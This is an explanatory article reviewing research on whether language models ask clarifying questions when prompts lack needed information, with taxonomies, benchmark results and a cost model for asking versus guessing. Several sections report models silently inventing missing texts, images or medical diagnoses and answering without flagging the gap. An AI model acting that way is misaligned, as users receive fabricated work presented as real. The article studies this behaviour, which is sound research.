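# Stress sets of under-specified prompts: testing whether language models know when to ask

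## What a stress set is and what it tests

A stress set of under-specified prompts is a collection of requests to a language model, each deliberately written without something the model needs to carry it out. It tests whether the model asks for the missing piece or guesses. A typical item is "Summarise this in three bullets" sent with no text attached.

A model might answer that request with a clarifying question, which is a question or direct request to the user for information the task needs. Here, it would ask for the text. It might instead invent a quarterly sales report and summarise it in three fluent bullets. That reply rests on a silent assumption, a guess that fills the gap without telling the user. Or the model might point out that no text arrived, assume that the user wants a template, and supply one. That reply rests on a stated assumption, a guess that the model tells the user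 about. The model might also decline to help. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write long answers, sorts replies in nearly the same way: those that asked, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no sign of recognising a gap.

Users can catch a wrong guess more easily when the model states its assumption, and they can correct it in one line. If the model doesn't state it, they have to spot the error unaided, which is easy with a summary of a non-existent report but much harder with a plausible calculation.

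### Under-specified, ambiguous and unknown

An under-specified prompt lacks information needed to carry it out as the user intends. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a query as under-specified if its words are consistent with several possible user goals. Read literally, this definition covers almost every prompt. For example, a user who pastes in a text and asks for bullet points has still not said how long the bullets should be. The paper therefore grades under-specification by severity. It is critical if a good answer is hard to give without the missing information, and minor if a good answer is possible anyway. The prompts in a stress set should be critically under-specified.

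*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a benchmark of reasoning problems with one fact withheld, uses a stricter definition. It represents a task as variables, constraints that link them, the values already given, and a target variable. The problem is under-specified if and only if the constraints and the given values do not determine the target. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If *x*₀ is the number of eggs she started with, *x*₁ the number she ate and *y* the number left, then *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ = 1. The problem does not give *x*₀, so *y* cannot be computed, but one question about *x*₀ would be enough to solve it.

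Ambiguity arises at an earlier stage, when a reader turns the words into a problem and finds more than one. "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), can be read as a request for a literal translation or for a cultural symbol, and each reading has its own answer. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that ambiguity is easier to detect than a missing fact, because both readings are present in the words, while a missing fact leaves no trace in the request and a model can assume a value for it. That is true of many word problems but less true of "Summarise this", where "this" refers to something the user hasn't supplied.

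The literature does not reliably distinguish ambiguity from under-specification. Su and Cardie list "Who was the president?" as ambiguous because the year is unspecified, although a missing year, like a missing number of eggs, looks much more like under-specification. A dataset's label is therefore a poor guide to which kind of prompt it contains.

A question can also go unanswered because the model lacks the knowledge. A clarifying question helps only if the user has the missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, offers a workable test: would the question become answerable if the user gave more detail? "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" passes, because the owner can weigh the dog. A question with no agreed answer fails, however much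 detail the user adds. A question about yesterday's election from someone who wants to learn the result also fails in practice.

### Why researchers write such prompts

The obvious alternative is to sample prompts from natural traffic, meaning the prompts people send to deployed systems for their own purposes. The choice between written and sampled tests predates chatbots. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues describe a European project of the mid-1990s that wrote about 5,000 test sentences each for English, French and German. They held that collected text had the advantage of being natural, while a written test suite gave control over the data, systematic coverage, and faulty items included on purpose. They made some faulty items by deleting an obligatory complement, so that the German for "The manager gives the talk" became "The manager gives". When the project ran the suite on a commercial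 French grammar checker, the program did well on agreement and badly on complementation, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

The word "stress" came into language evaluation from engineering. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of testing a system "beyond normal operational capacity" to find its weaknesses. The systems they tested had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When they appended "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair, which cannot change the right answer, the best system's accuracy fell from 74% to 47%, a weakness that did not show up on the ordinary benchmark.

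The main benefit of writing under-specified prompts is that the author knows what is missing. Someone who reads a logged prompt has to guess what its sender had in mind, and Herlihy and colleagues concede that reasonable annotators who cannot see the user's goal may disagree about whether a query is under-specified. An author can avoid this problem by removing a piece from a complete request. Kirichenko and colleagues built part of their collection this way, by copying maths and science questions and deleting everything before the final question. The original then serves as a matched control, because it includes the missing information and the model has no need to ask.

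Because the author knows what information is missing, they can also decide the right reply in advance. In the problem about Janet, the right reply asks about the eggs she started with, and a scorer can check for that question without judging tone or helpfulness.

Rare kinds of under-specified prompt can be hard to collect in useful numbers. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, notes that benchmarks drawn from collected text reflect natural frequencies and so may miss a wide range of phenomena. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 500 arrives with its attachment forgotten. A researcher would have to read about 60,000 prompts to collect 120 of these, but could write 120 in a day or two. Filtering a sample can also remove relevant prompts. Herlihy and colleagues drew 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public set of chatbot conversations, and their automatic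 classifier marked more than 23% as critically under-specified, so the general condition is common. But they kept only English queries of at least three words, which excluded prompts such as "Summarise." and "Fix this."

Three types of prompt suit a stress set because it is easy to see that something is missing: the missing-object command ("Translate into French." with nothing to translate), the deictic reference ("Fix this." with nothing to show what "this" is) and the continuity instruction ("Same format as last time." at the start of a new conversation). No published set seems to consist of exactly these three, so the evidence comes from similar prompts, such as trivia questions with a name removed or maths problems with a number removed.

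The drawback of this control is that the score depends on the mix of prompts the author chooses. Take an invented model that asks on 90% of missing-object commands and 30% of continuity instructions. Its hit rate, the share of prompts needing a question on which it asks one, is 60% on a set with equal numbers of each. The same model's hit rate is 78% on a set with four commands to every continuity instruction. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, notes that any test is a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and that how its authors select the sample strongly affects whether the score supports their claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) accordingly treats written suites as a way to locate failures rather than as something to "solve".

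Test builders can use more than one method. In 1995, Stephan Oepen and Klaus Netter argued that written test suites should build on natural text wherever possible, according to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020).

### Three abilities in one score

A model given the prompt "Summarise this in three bullets." with no text attached can fail in three ways. It may not notice that the text is missing, it may notice and answer anyway, or it may ask for the wrong thing, such as whether the user wants a formal or an informal tone. A score that counts replies with a question mark does not distinguish between noticing the gap, choosing to ask, and asking for the right thing. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to measure such components separately, and the evidence suggests that a model can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

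Su and Cardie tested whether models that notice ambiguity also ask about it. They gave 1,000 factual questions to ten models, all of them old by now (the newest was GPT-4.1). When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Part of the gap probably comes from a bias toward the label "ambiguous", because most of the models also gave it to many clear questions, and a model that gave it to every question would score 100% on the ambiguous half. But a 5% rate of asking is too low for this bias to explain the whole gap. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly labelling about 90% of the clear questions and between 15% and 27% of the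 ambiguous ones. A test of noticing therefore needs complete prompts as much as a test of asking does.

A model can also recognize that a problem is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Huang and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, logic problems with up to four necessary facts removed. On average, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when they had to pick out two missing facts, none chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time. The models solved the same problems once they had the facts, so a lack of reasoning ability was not the cause. Mentions of the particular missing facts in the models' written reasoning predicted whether they recovered from a bad first question, while general remarks that more information was needed had almost no relation to recovery.

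This third ability matters more for some gaps than for others. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which instructions for stacking coloured blocks left out a colour or a number. Three models asked 168 clarifying questions between them, and all but four were about the omitted item. "Summarise this" is much more like the block instructions than the logic problems, because it has only one gap, which is obvious once noticed. A low score on such prompts would point to a weakness in the first two abilities.

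### Where the idea came from

Search engine researchers had long studied vague queries. For large language models, *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), an early and influential paper, defined the task of selective clarification, which means asking for clarification when a question needs it and otherwise just answering. Its dataset has 200 matched pairs, each made by removing one piece of information from a trivia question. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?".

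Their method first had the model judge whether a question was ambiguous, using a few labelled examples. If it was, a second prompt told the model to write a clarifying question. Another language model, which could see the complete version of the question, replied as the user, and the first model then answered. To discourage needless questions, they multiplied the credit for a correct answer by 0.8 whenever the model had asked about a complete question. With this penalty, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI scored 34% by default, when it almost never asked, and 38% when told to ask about ambiguous questions. It scored 48% when made to ask every time, and 54% with their method, which asked selectively. Without the penalty, asking every time scored 53.5% and asking selectively scored 54.75%, so most of the selective method's lead over constant asking comes from the penalty.

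The same model could thus identify the incomplete questions, but by default it did nothing about them. Kuhn and colleagues guessed that this was because its training data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions, but they did not pursue the explanation further.

Two years later, Herlihy and colleagues studied the cause. They first catalogued how chatbots respond to under-specified requests. When asked "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", a chatbot can refuse, answer directly ("Yes, it is!"), hedge with a long list of factors, clarify with up to three questions, or interrogate with more than three. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when critical information was missing.

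They attribute this to the way developers tune chatbots on human ratings. An annotator typically compares single replies to one request, and so never sees the later turn in which the user has answered a clarifying question and the model gives a better answer. The question therefore looks unhelpful next to an attempt at an answer, even a wrong or wordy one, and training on such ratings favours answering at once. Annotators' preferences may also differ from those of users; earlier work had found that annotators prefer longer replies.

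A simulation supports the first half of this argument. GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user with hidden preferences, and each recommendation was scored by the share of preferences it met. Asking a clarifying question scored zero on the first turn, since it recommended no film, but after the second turn it scored higher than answering directly, most clearly for the critically under-specified requests. A rater who stopped after one turn would therefore have preferred the worse strategy. However, the simulated user answered every question truthfully and never lost patience. The experiment also does not show that single-turn ratings produced GPT-4's habit, because it did not compare models trained in different ways, and the paper presents the link as a conjecture. Kirichenko and colleagues come a little closer to testing that link with an open model whose developers released a version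 from each stage of training. Later training made the model better overall at declining to answer unanswerable questions, but not at declining those with missing context.

If the diagnosis is right, the remedy is to train on whole conversations, and two groups have since tried it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the model for asking only when the user's question is ambiguous, and separately for asking clarifying questions whose answers make the correct reply more likely. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) hides part of the request from the assistant and varies how patient the simulated user is. It reports that what the assistant learns carries over to human users.

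## Three prompt types and what each leaves out

Whether a missing-object command, a deictic reference or a continuity instruction is under-specified depends on what else the model has access to. The piece that the prompt seems to lack could be further down in the same message, in an attachment, in an earlier turn, in memory kept between conversations, or in a file that the model can open with a tool. "Fix this." is a complete request when a broken function follows it. "Same format as last time." is complete for an assistant with last month's report in its memory, but incomplete for the same model without that memory. A prompt therefore belongs in a stress set only if the missing piece is in none of these five places, and a result applies only to the set-up that the researchers tested.

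*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) draws on a classification of such gaps that the linguist Markus Egg published in 2010. Its dataset, DUST, pairs 2,123 underspecified English sentences with more specific versions. About nine in ten belong to a class of sentences that have a single grammatical analysis but leave part of their meaning open. This class covers both pointing expressions and sentences with missing information, such as "Don't spend too much", which is paired with "Don't spend too much cash".

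In 74% of cases (chance is 50%), Mistral 7B, the best model tested, gave a higher probability to correctly labelled pairs than to pairs with the labels swapped. But when the prompt did not mention underspecification, the models favoured one reading of an underspecified sentence about as strongly as one reading of a specified sentence. This resembles the gap that Su and Cardie later found between noticing and asking. However, the models are now very old, and the sentences are not requests to an assistant. Many come from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and a stress set omits the surrounding page, from which someone who reads "Do not slurp." can usually tell what not to slurp.

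### Missing-object commands

A verb's arguments are the participants its meaning requires. "Summarise" has two, someone who summarises and something to summarise. An English command normally omits the first, because it is whoever the speaker is addressing. A missing-object command omits the second too. Recipe writers often do this ("Bake for 20 minutes"), and the cook understands because the dish is in front of them. The prompts and replies below and in the later tables of examples are illustrations.

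| Prompt | What is missing | A typical wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate into French." | The text | "Traduire en français.", a translation of the command itself |
| "Summarise." | The document | A summary of an invented report |
| "Proofread and send back a clean copy." | The draft | An invented letter with no mistakes in it |
| "Convert to a table." | The data | A table of made-up products and prices |
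| "Shorten to 100 words." | The text | 100 words on a subject the model picked |

The missing object would usually be in the message or an attachment, since people tend to send the material with the command. An earlier turn can also supply it. For example, "Translate into French." is complete if the model has just drafted a letter. A file can also supply it if the model has access to a folder with one obvious candidate. Stored memory is a less likely source.

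A prompt can lack an input, which is the material to work on, or a parameter, which is a setting for the job. "Translate." lacks both an input (the text) and a parameter (the target language). "Book a table." has its object but lacks parameters such as the restaurant, date, time and number of guests. A parameter often has a sensible default, or a stored preference may supply it, so a model can sometimes make a reasonable guess and say that it guessed. A missing input, such as the contents of someone's letter, has no default. The missing-object type covers only missing inputs, so prompts like "Book a table." need a separate label if a set includes them.

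Several groups have withheld an input and recorded what models did. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailSafeQA, a benchmark of 220 questions and writing tasks about companies' annual reports. One condition leaves out the report but keeps the prompt text that normally introduces it, as if an upload had failed. A good reply declines the task and tells the user that the document is unavailable. Another language model graded the replies. The 24 tested models met this standard on 21% to 68% of items, with GPT-4o at 43% and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at 22%.

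Of the 24 models, 23 did better when the researchers supplied an irrelevant report than when they supplied none. Perhaps an irrelevant report gives the model something to check the question against, whereas with no report, nothing conflicts with a guess. Models also did worse on writing tasks, such as drafting a blog post, than on questions. Averaged over absent and irrelevant documents, GPT-4o replied acceptably to 50% of the questions and 25% of the writing tasks. Only about 37 items were writing tasks, so the individual figures are rough, but every model did worse on them. Most missing-object commands call for a piece of text rather than a fact, so they are probably closer in difficulty to the writing tasks.

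Reasoning models may do worse when the document is absent. Two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 21% and 24% in that condition, while Qwen's own chat versions of the same sizes scored 61% and 68%. The versions differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives an example that is almost a bare command, a request to summarise "the following article" with no article after it. GPT-4o replied with a summary of an article it had invented. The prompts in the paper's benchmark, FaithQA, are more complicated. Each calls for three pieces of material, such as three articles to compare, but supplies only two. Seven models from 2024 or earlier replied perfectly to between 4% and 29% of these prompts, depending on the model and the task.

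These percentages are shaky. GPT-4o graded the replies by splitting each request into requirements and checking how many the reply met, which is an awkward measure when the right reply meets none. Hao and colleagues compared the grades with human judgement only on prompts that had nothing missing. Their descriptions of the replies are more useful. Sometimes a model made up the missing article without comment (a silent assumption) or called the article hypothetical and analysed it anyway (a stated assumption). A model could also change the task. Asked how well a response answered a query about an article, with one of the three missing, it would instead grade how well the response summarised the article.

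More recent models with tools have similar trouble. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about spreadsheets and other data files, along with a sandbox for opening the files and running code. The researchers damaged the data in seven ways, including removing a file that the question required while leaving the question unchanged. A reply earned full credit if it declined or asked for clarification and gave the right reason, and half credit if it recognised the problem but offered a speculative or substitute answer. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24% across all seven kinds of damage, and the others averaged between 6% and 15%.

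Models earned an average of 16.5% credit when information was deleted, but only 0.5% when it was contradictory. For every kind of damage, the most common outcome was a reply that earned no credit. Models gave more full refusals when a column was missing than for other kinds of damage. They gave half-credit replies more often when a file was missing, possibly because the remaining files still allowed some calculation. Shi and colleagues examined the no-credit replies on one of the two source datasets and found that in 75% of them, the model answered without indicating that anything was wrong.

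None of these figures estimates how often a model would ask for clarification if the whole prompt were "Summarise." TrustDABench and FaithQA still give the model other material, and FailSafeQA gives it a detailed question about a company, all of which helps it produce a plausible answer. A one-word command gives it much less to build on and makes the missing information easier to notice.

### Evidence from missing images

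Rates from tests with missing images don't carry over to missing-object commands. A user who asks about a rash and forgets the photo makes the same slip as one who writes "Summarise." and forgets the text, but the question about the rash already suggests likely answers, and researchers sometimes tell the model that an image is attached.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) sent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images from 20 categories without attaching the images. On average, the models described details of the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

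These replies can be correct. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, apparently because they could infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and general knowledge. A scorer who checks only for correct answers would therefore miss many silent assumptions.

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) extended this work at Carnegie Mellon University by sending Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11,700 requests for a diagnosis from a missing image. The requests concerned a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a mole, and most gave the patient's age, sex and race. The university's announcement, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), reports that overall the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time and declined the other 82%.

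The models behind that average differed widely. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in about half of its replies, across all 36 combinations of patient and image type. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for only six combinations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely invented any. In one of Claude's six, a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", and Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. A test with only one wording for each gap could make a model look far better or far worse than it is.

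The requests pushed the models towards an answer in two ways. The prompt stated that one image was attached, and the reply had to be a completed form with no field for a question, although the model could leave the diagnosis field empty. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma replies, the written reasoning included a caveat that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained a disease name. A program that extracted only the diagnosis would miss that caveat.

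### Deictic references

A deictic expression takes its referent, the thing it stands for, from the situation in which someone uses it. "This", "here" and "the one on the left" are examples.

| Prompt | What is missing | A typical wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix this." | The thing to fix | A repair to an invented piece of code |
| "Is this safe to eat?" | The food | "Yes, as long as you store it properly." |
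| "What does the red one mean?" | The chart, sign or dashboard | An explanation of a car's oil warning light |
| "Go with the second one." | The list of options | "Great choice!", then a plan for an invented option |
| "Why is that line there?" | The drawing, document or code | A general account of why designers use lines |

An attachment such as a photo or screenshot, pasted text, or an earlier turn could supply most of these referents. If a coding assistant can read the file the user has open, it might be able to answer "Why is that line there?" without asking for clarification. Stored memory helps less, because the user is usually pointing at something in front of them now.

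The word "this" can point at something in the situation, as when someone writes "Fix this." above a screenshot, or refer back to earlier text, as when they write it after three paragraphs of an essay. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) follows the linguist Stephen Levinson in reserving "deictic" for expressions that depend on the physical setting, such as "the book on the right side", and treats words that depend on earlier language separately. It makes sense for a stress set to group the two together, because a user who opens an empty chat with "Fix this." has supplied neither a setting nor a text, and nobody can tell which one they meant.

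It matters more whether the expression has no candidate referent or several. "Fix this." in an empty conversation has none, so a model can only ask an open question, such as "What would you like me to fix?". DUST has an example with two candidates: "The bag is on the chair. It is green." Here a model can ask whether the user means the bag or the chair. If a model doesn't ask when there is no candidate, it has to invent one, and the user will probably notice. With two equally likely candidates, a silent guess is right half the time, so a model that never asks can seem to understand. Prompts with several candidates are ambiguous as well as under-specified and should carry their own label.

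Jiang and colleagues measured the cost of vague references that refer back. In their tests, a language model plans the actions of a simulated household robot, which might have to heat a potato and put it somewhere. The model receives a conversation followed by an instruction. The researchers combined three kinds of wording with three kinds of conversation, which gives nine levels of vagueness:

| | Full conversation | Misleading name added | Misleading name added, some nouns removed |
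|---|---|---|---|
| Object named throughout | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object named in the conversation but not in the instruction | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Object named only at its first mention | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The level numbers don't indicate difficulty. A vague instruction might use "it" or "the heated one" instead of "the potato". An example of a misleading name is "Mrs. Rose" for a family member in a house that contains a rose.

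Vague wording lowered task success by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the planning method. Changes to the conversation had a much smaller effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and a full conversation, success fell from 46.9% when the wording named the object throughout to 30.1% when the instruction was vague and 22.1% when almost all the wording was vague. The share of tasks on which this model failed to identify the right object rose from 22.6% to 53.9%, while errors in carrying out the plan became less common. The share of failures to identify the object fell from 53.9% to 40.1% when the model rewrote the instruction in clear terms before planning. So in some of the failures, the model could have worked out which object was meant but didn't do so before acting.

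In most of these trials the conversation contained the answer, so the drop in success mainly reflects poor use of available information. Jiang and colleagues came closer to a stress set when they removed the conversation altogether. The Llama planner then failed to identify the object 85% of the time under the vaguest wording. But the score counted only completed tasks, so a robot would have received no credit for asking "Which one?" The planners also ran mostly on small models, chosen because robots often have limited onboard computing power.

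### Continuity instructions

A continuity instruction relies on earlier work or conversation.

| Prompt | What is missing | A typical wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue." | The unfinished text | The next scene of an invented story |
| "Same format as last time." | The earlier format, and perhaps the new content | A generic template that the model calls "the same format" |
| "Make the usual changes to the report below." (report included) | What the usual changes are | A light general edit |
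| "Pick up where we left off on Tuesday." | What the user had decided and finished by then | An invented recap and a list of next steps |
| "Now do the next one." | The list, and the place reached in it | Work on an item that was never on the list |

These prompts refer to three kinds of earlier work. "Continue." means "continue this output", and the model needs the text so far. Earlier turns nearly always supply it, so it is missing mainly when the user starts a new chat or the conversation exceeds the model's context window. "Same format as last time." and "Make the usual changes" mean "repeat that method", and the model needs a description of the method or a sample of the result, which might be in stored memory or a file from the last occasion. "Pick up where we left off on Tuesday." means "resume our earlier session", and the model needs a record of the state of the work, which could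 come from stored memory or project notes.

Of the three types, an instruction to repeat a method is the easiest to mistake for a complete request. When a user provides a report and asks for "the usual changes", the model can produce a competent edit that is unrelated to the changes the user means. A colleague who had the same message but no memory of previous reports would notice the problem only by stopping at the word "usual".

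People who work together naturally give continuity instructions. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who keep referring to the same thing shorten their descriptions as they build up shared knowledge. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this process for smart-home assistants in 1,780 simulated dialogues, each containing four increasingly short versions of a command. The first is complete, asking the assistant to turn on the bedroom air conditioner and set it to 26 degrees at 10 p.m. The second omits the room. The third also omits the operation and its settings, and asks the assistant to "do something" with the air conditioner before bedtime. The fourth names only the device and adds, "Could you take care of it for me tonight?"

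The researchers tested ten models with and without access to the dialogue history. These are the shares of commands that GPT-4o executed correctly in the part of the dataset where three people with different preferences share a home:

| What the command leaves out | Without history | With retrieved history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.0% | 93.1% |
| Room | 5.1% | 92.7% |
| Room, operation and settings | 1.0% | 76.1% |
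| Everything except the device | 1.3% | 55.7% |

The low figures without history are no surprise, since nobody could infer 26 degrees from "take care of it". They show that the shortened commands lack necessary information, but not how often GPT-4o would have asked for it, because the model got credit only for executing the right operation. The figures with history are more troubling, because GPT-4o still failed on almost half of the shortest commands when Shan and colleagues gave it the relevant past dialogue. An assistant with memory can therefore fail on a command like "Same as last time" even when it has a record of the earlier request.

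Models can also do worse when a prompt leaves out less. Shan and colleagues tested Sasha, a home assistant that can look up past interactions, running on a small model. It executed 23% of commands correctly when only the room was missing, but 43% when the command named only the device. They attribute this to Sasha failing to decide when to use its memory. If so, Sasha does worse on nearly complete commands because they seem to need no lookup, as does a prompt like "Make the usual changes to the report below."

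GPT-4o wrote PEC-Home's commands by following the researchers' rules, so the four steps are tidier than real speech. But Shan and colleagues report that real users in a pilot study also tended to drop the room and the operation as shared context grew.

### Prompts that fit two types

"Do the same with this." relies on an earlier method and also points at new material. "Summarise this." has a verb with nothing to act on, but a pointing word fills the place of the object. A test author needs a rule for filing such prompts. A workable one is to consider only the pieces that are actually missing, and to file the prompt under the first type that applies:

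1. Continuity instruction, if the prompt relies on earlier work that the model cannot see.
2. Deictic reference, if a pointing expression has no referent or several.
3. Missing-object command, if the verb has no expressed object and nothing in the context supplies one.

By this rule, "Summarise." is a missing-object command and "Summarise this." is a deictic reference. "Do the same with this." is a continuity instruction in an empty conversation, even if the user attaches the new text, because "the same" is still unexplained. If the earlier work is visible and only the new text is missing, the prompt is a deictic reference.

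The order is a convention. Continuity comes first because users usually find the earlier work harder to supply than the new material, and because a model that asks only for the file will still lack the context to use it. A second label can record any other missing piece, so a scorer can check whether the model asked for both.

The author should decide how to classify prompts that fit two types before running the test, because the choice changes the scores. Suppose a set has 120 prompts: 40 missing-object commands, 35 deictic references, 35 continuity instructions and 10 that are both deictic references and continuity instructions. A model asks for clarification on 28 of the 35 deictic references, 14 of the 35 continuity instructions and 9 of the 10 mixed prompts. If the mixed prompts count as continuity instructions, the hit rate for that type is 23 out of 45, or 51%. If they count as deictic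 references, the same replies give continuity instructions a hit rate of 14 out of 35, or 40%.

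## When asking is the right reply

Whoever writes a stress set needs a rule for when a question is the correct reply to a prompt, because answering a question takes the user time and a guess is sometimes good enough.

### Guessing against asking

Suppose that a right result is worth *R* to the user, a wrong one costs *L*, and a question costs *c*. Let *p* be the chance that a guess gives the right result, and *q* the chance of a right result after asking. On average:

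- Guessing earns *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which equals *p*(*R* + *L*) − *L*.
- Asking earns *qR* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*, which equals *q*(*R* + *L*) − *L* − *c*.

Asking therefore wins when *p* < *q* − *c*/(*R* + *L*). The sum *R* + *L* is the difference between a right and a wrong result, so the threshold depends on how expensive a question is relative to what is at stake. Here are three cases in which the user's answer always leads to a right result (*q* = 1):

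| Case | *R* | *L* | *c* | Ask if a guess is less likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-building game | 10 | 10 | 5 | 75% |
| Deleting a file | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Writing a draft | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 58% |

The first row uses the scoring of Build What I Mean, the block-stacking game from *When Contextual Inference Fails*. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) derived the same 75% threshold in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* for a system that plays the game. The system's best guess at a missing number of blocks was right about 65% of the time, so they made it ask. At that rate, guessing earns 3 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. When they switched the questions off, the share of correct structures fell from 94.6% to 76.7%.

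The other two rows use invented values. If a user writes "Delete the old version" and two files fit, a model that assigns 90% probability to one of them should still ask. Asking ten times lowers the score by 5 points in total, while one wrong deletion in ten lowers it by 10 compared with a right one. If the user wants a thank-you note and hasn't said how formal it should be, a model with a 60% chance of choosing the right tone should write it without asking, because the user can easily reject a bad draft.

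For many prompts in a stress set, the exact penalties hardly matter. A model that receives "Translate into French." with no text has almost no chance of guessing the text, so asking is the better reply in all three cases. The penalties matter when a guess has a real chance of being right, as when a word like "this" could refer to either of two things or a request specifies "the usual length".

### Questions that don't help

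A badly worded question can be worse than a guess. In the block game, another language model answers the questions using only the coordinates of the finished structure. When Whitten and colleagues' system asked "How many blocks should be in the stack?", the answer was wrong 23% of the time because the question didn't specify which stack. With *q* at 0.77, the threshold drops from 75% to 52%, and the system's 65% guess becomes the better choice. Whitten and colleagues fixed this by naming the stack's colour in the question.

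A user may also be unable to give a useful answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who have different personalities and leave out some of their requirements. On information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases and met it in only 10. When agents received the original request, they met the same requirements 61% of the time. In one failure, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant, but all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, and the website had data only for 2024. Asking worked better on tasks that required an action, where agents met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases. The samples are small, and real users may know more about what they want than simulated ones.

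The drawbacks of asking also vary. In *LHAW*, a study of agents on long tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three: the interruption to the user, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that a person who supervises several tasks has limited attention, so a question about one task takes attention that another may need. But the delay matters less if the agent has independent work to do in the meantime.

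Users also differ in how they want missing details handled. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants remember such preferences, distinguishes users who want the assistant to fill gaps with safe defaults, those who want all the questions at once, and those who want one at a time. A stress set usually contains no information about the user, so its author has to choose a value of *c* and report it.

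### Alternatives to a question

A model with access to files, memory or a database can sometimes look up the missing piece. When the information is there and searching is less trouble than interrupting the user, looking it up is better than asking. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps in a simulated customer service benchmark at which information was missing. In 89.1% of them, the agent needed a fact about the world, such as the state of a booking or a company rule. The other 10.9% concerned something on the user's side. These shares would be very different in an empty chat with no tools.

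To choose between asking the user and looking something up, their method first has a language model propose several readings of the user's goal. For each reading, it estimates how likely each possible next action is. The total uncertainty about the next action, measured as entropy, is the disagreement between the readings plus the average uncertainty within each reading. If the disagreement is high, the agent asks the user. If the disagreement is low but the uncertainty within readings is high, the agent looks something up.

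A passenger who asks for "a later flight" could mean later today or tomorrow. If both readings are equally likely and each points to one definite action, the agent has one bit of uncertainty, all of it from disagreement between the readings, so it should ask. If the passenger clearly means today but the agent doesn't know whether the ticket allows changes, the uncertainty lies within a single reading, and the agent should check the rules. When both kinds of uncertainty are high, the method asks first, because the fact worth looking up may depend on what the user wants. The method used small models throughout and completed 28% of the benchmark's tasks, about 5 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

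Agents sometimes ask when they don't need to and sometimes fail to ask when they should. *EA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents given imperfect instructions, describes an agent that asked the user for information already in its task files. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions that each fit several people or works, where only the user can say which one is meant. Agents that kept searching instead of asking often did worse than agents that guessed. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) uses a sensible criterion for when to ask. Its tests of initiative withhold facts that the agent can't infer from either its memory or the current request.

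A stated assumption can also beat a question, because it makes a wrong guess less harmful. Suppose a wrong letter does the user 1 unit of harm if they send it without noticing the mistake, but only 0.2 if the model's note helps them catch it. With *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, a silent guess beats asking only when the model is more than 75% sure, while a stated guess does so above 58%. A model that is 65% sure should therefore write the letter and say what it assumed, though asking would still be better than guessing silently.

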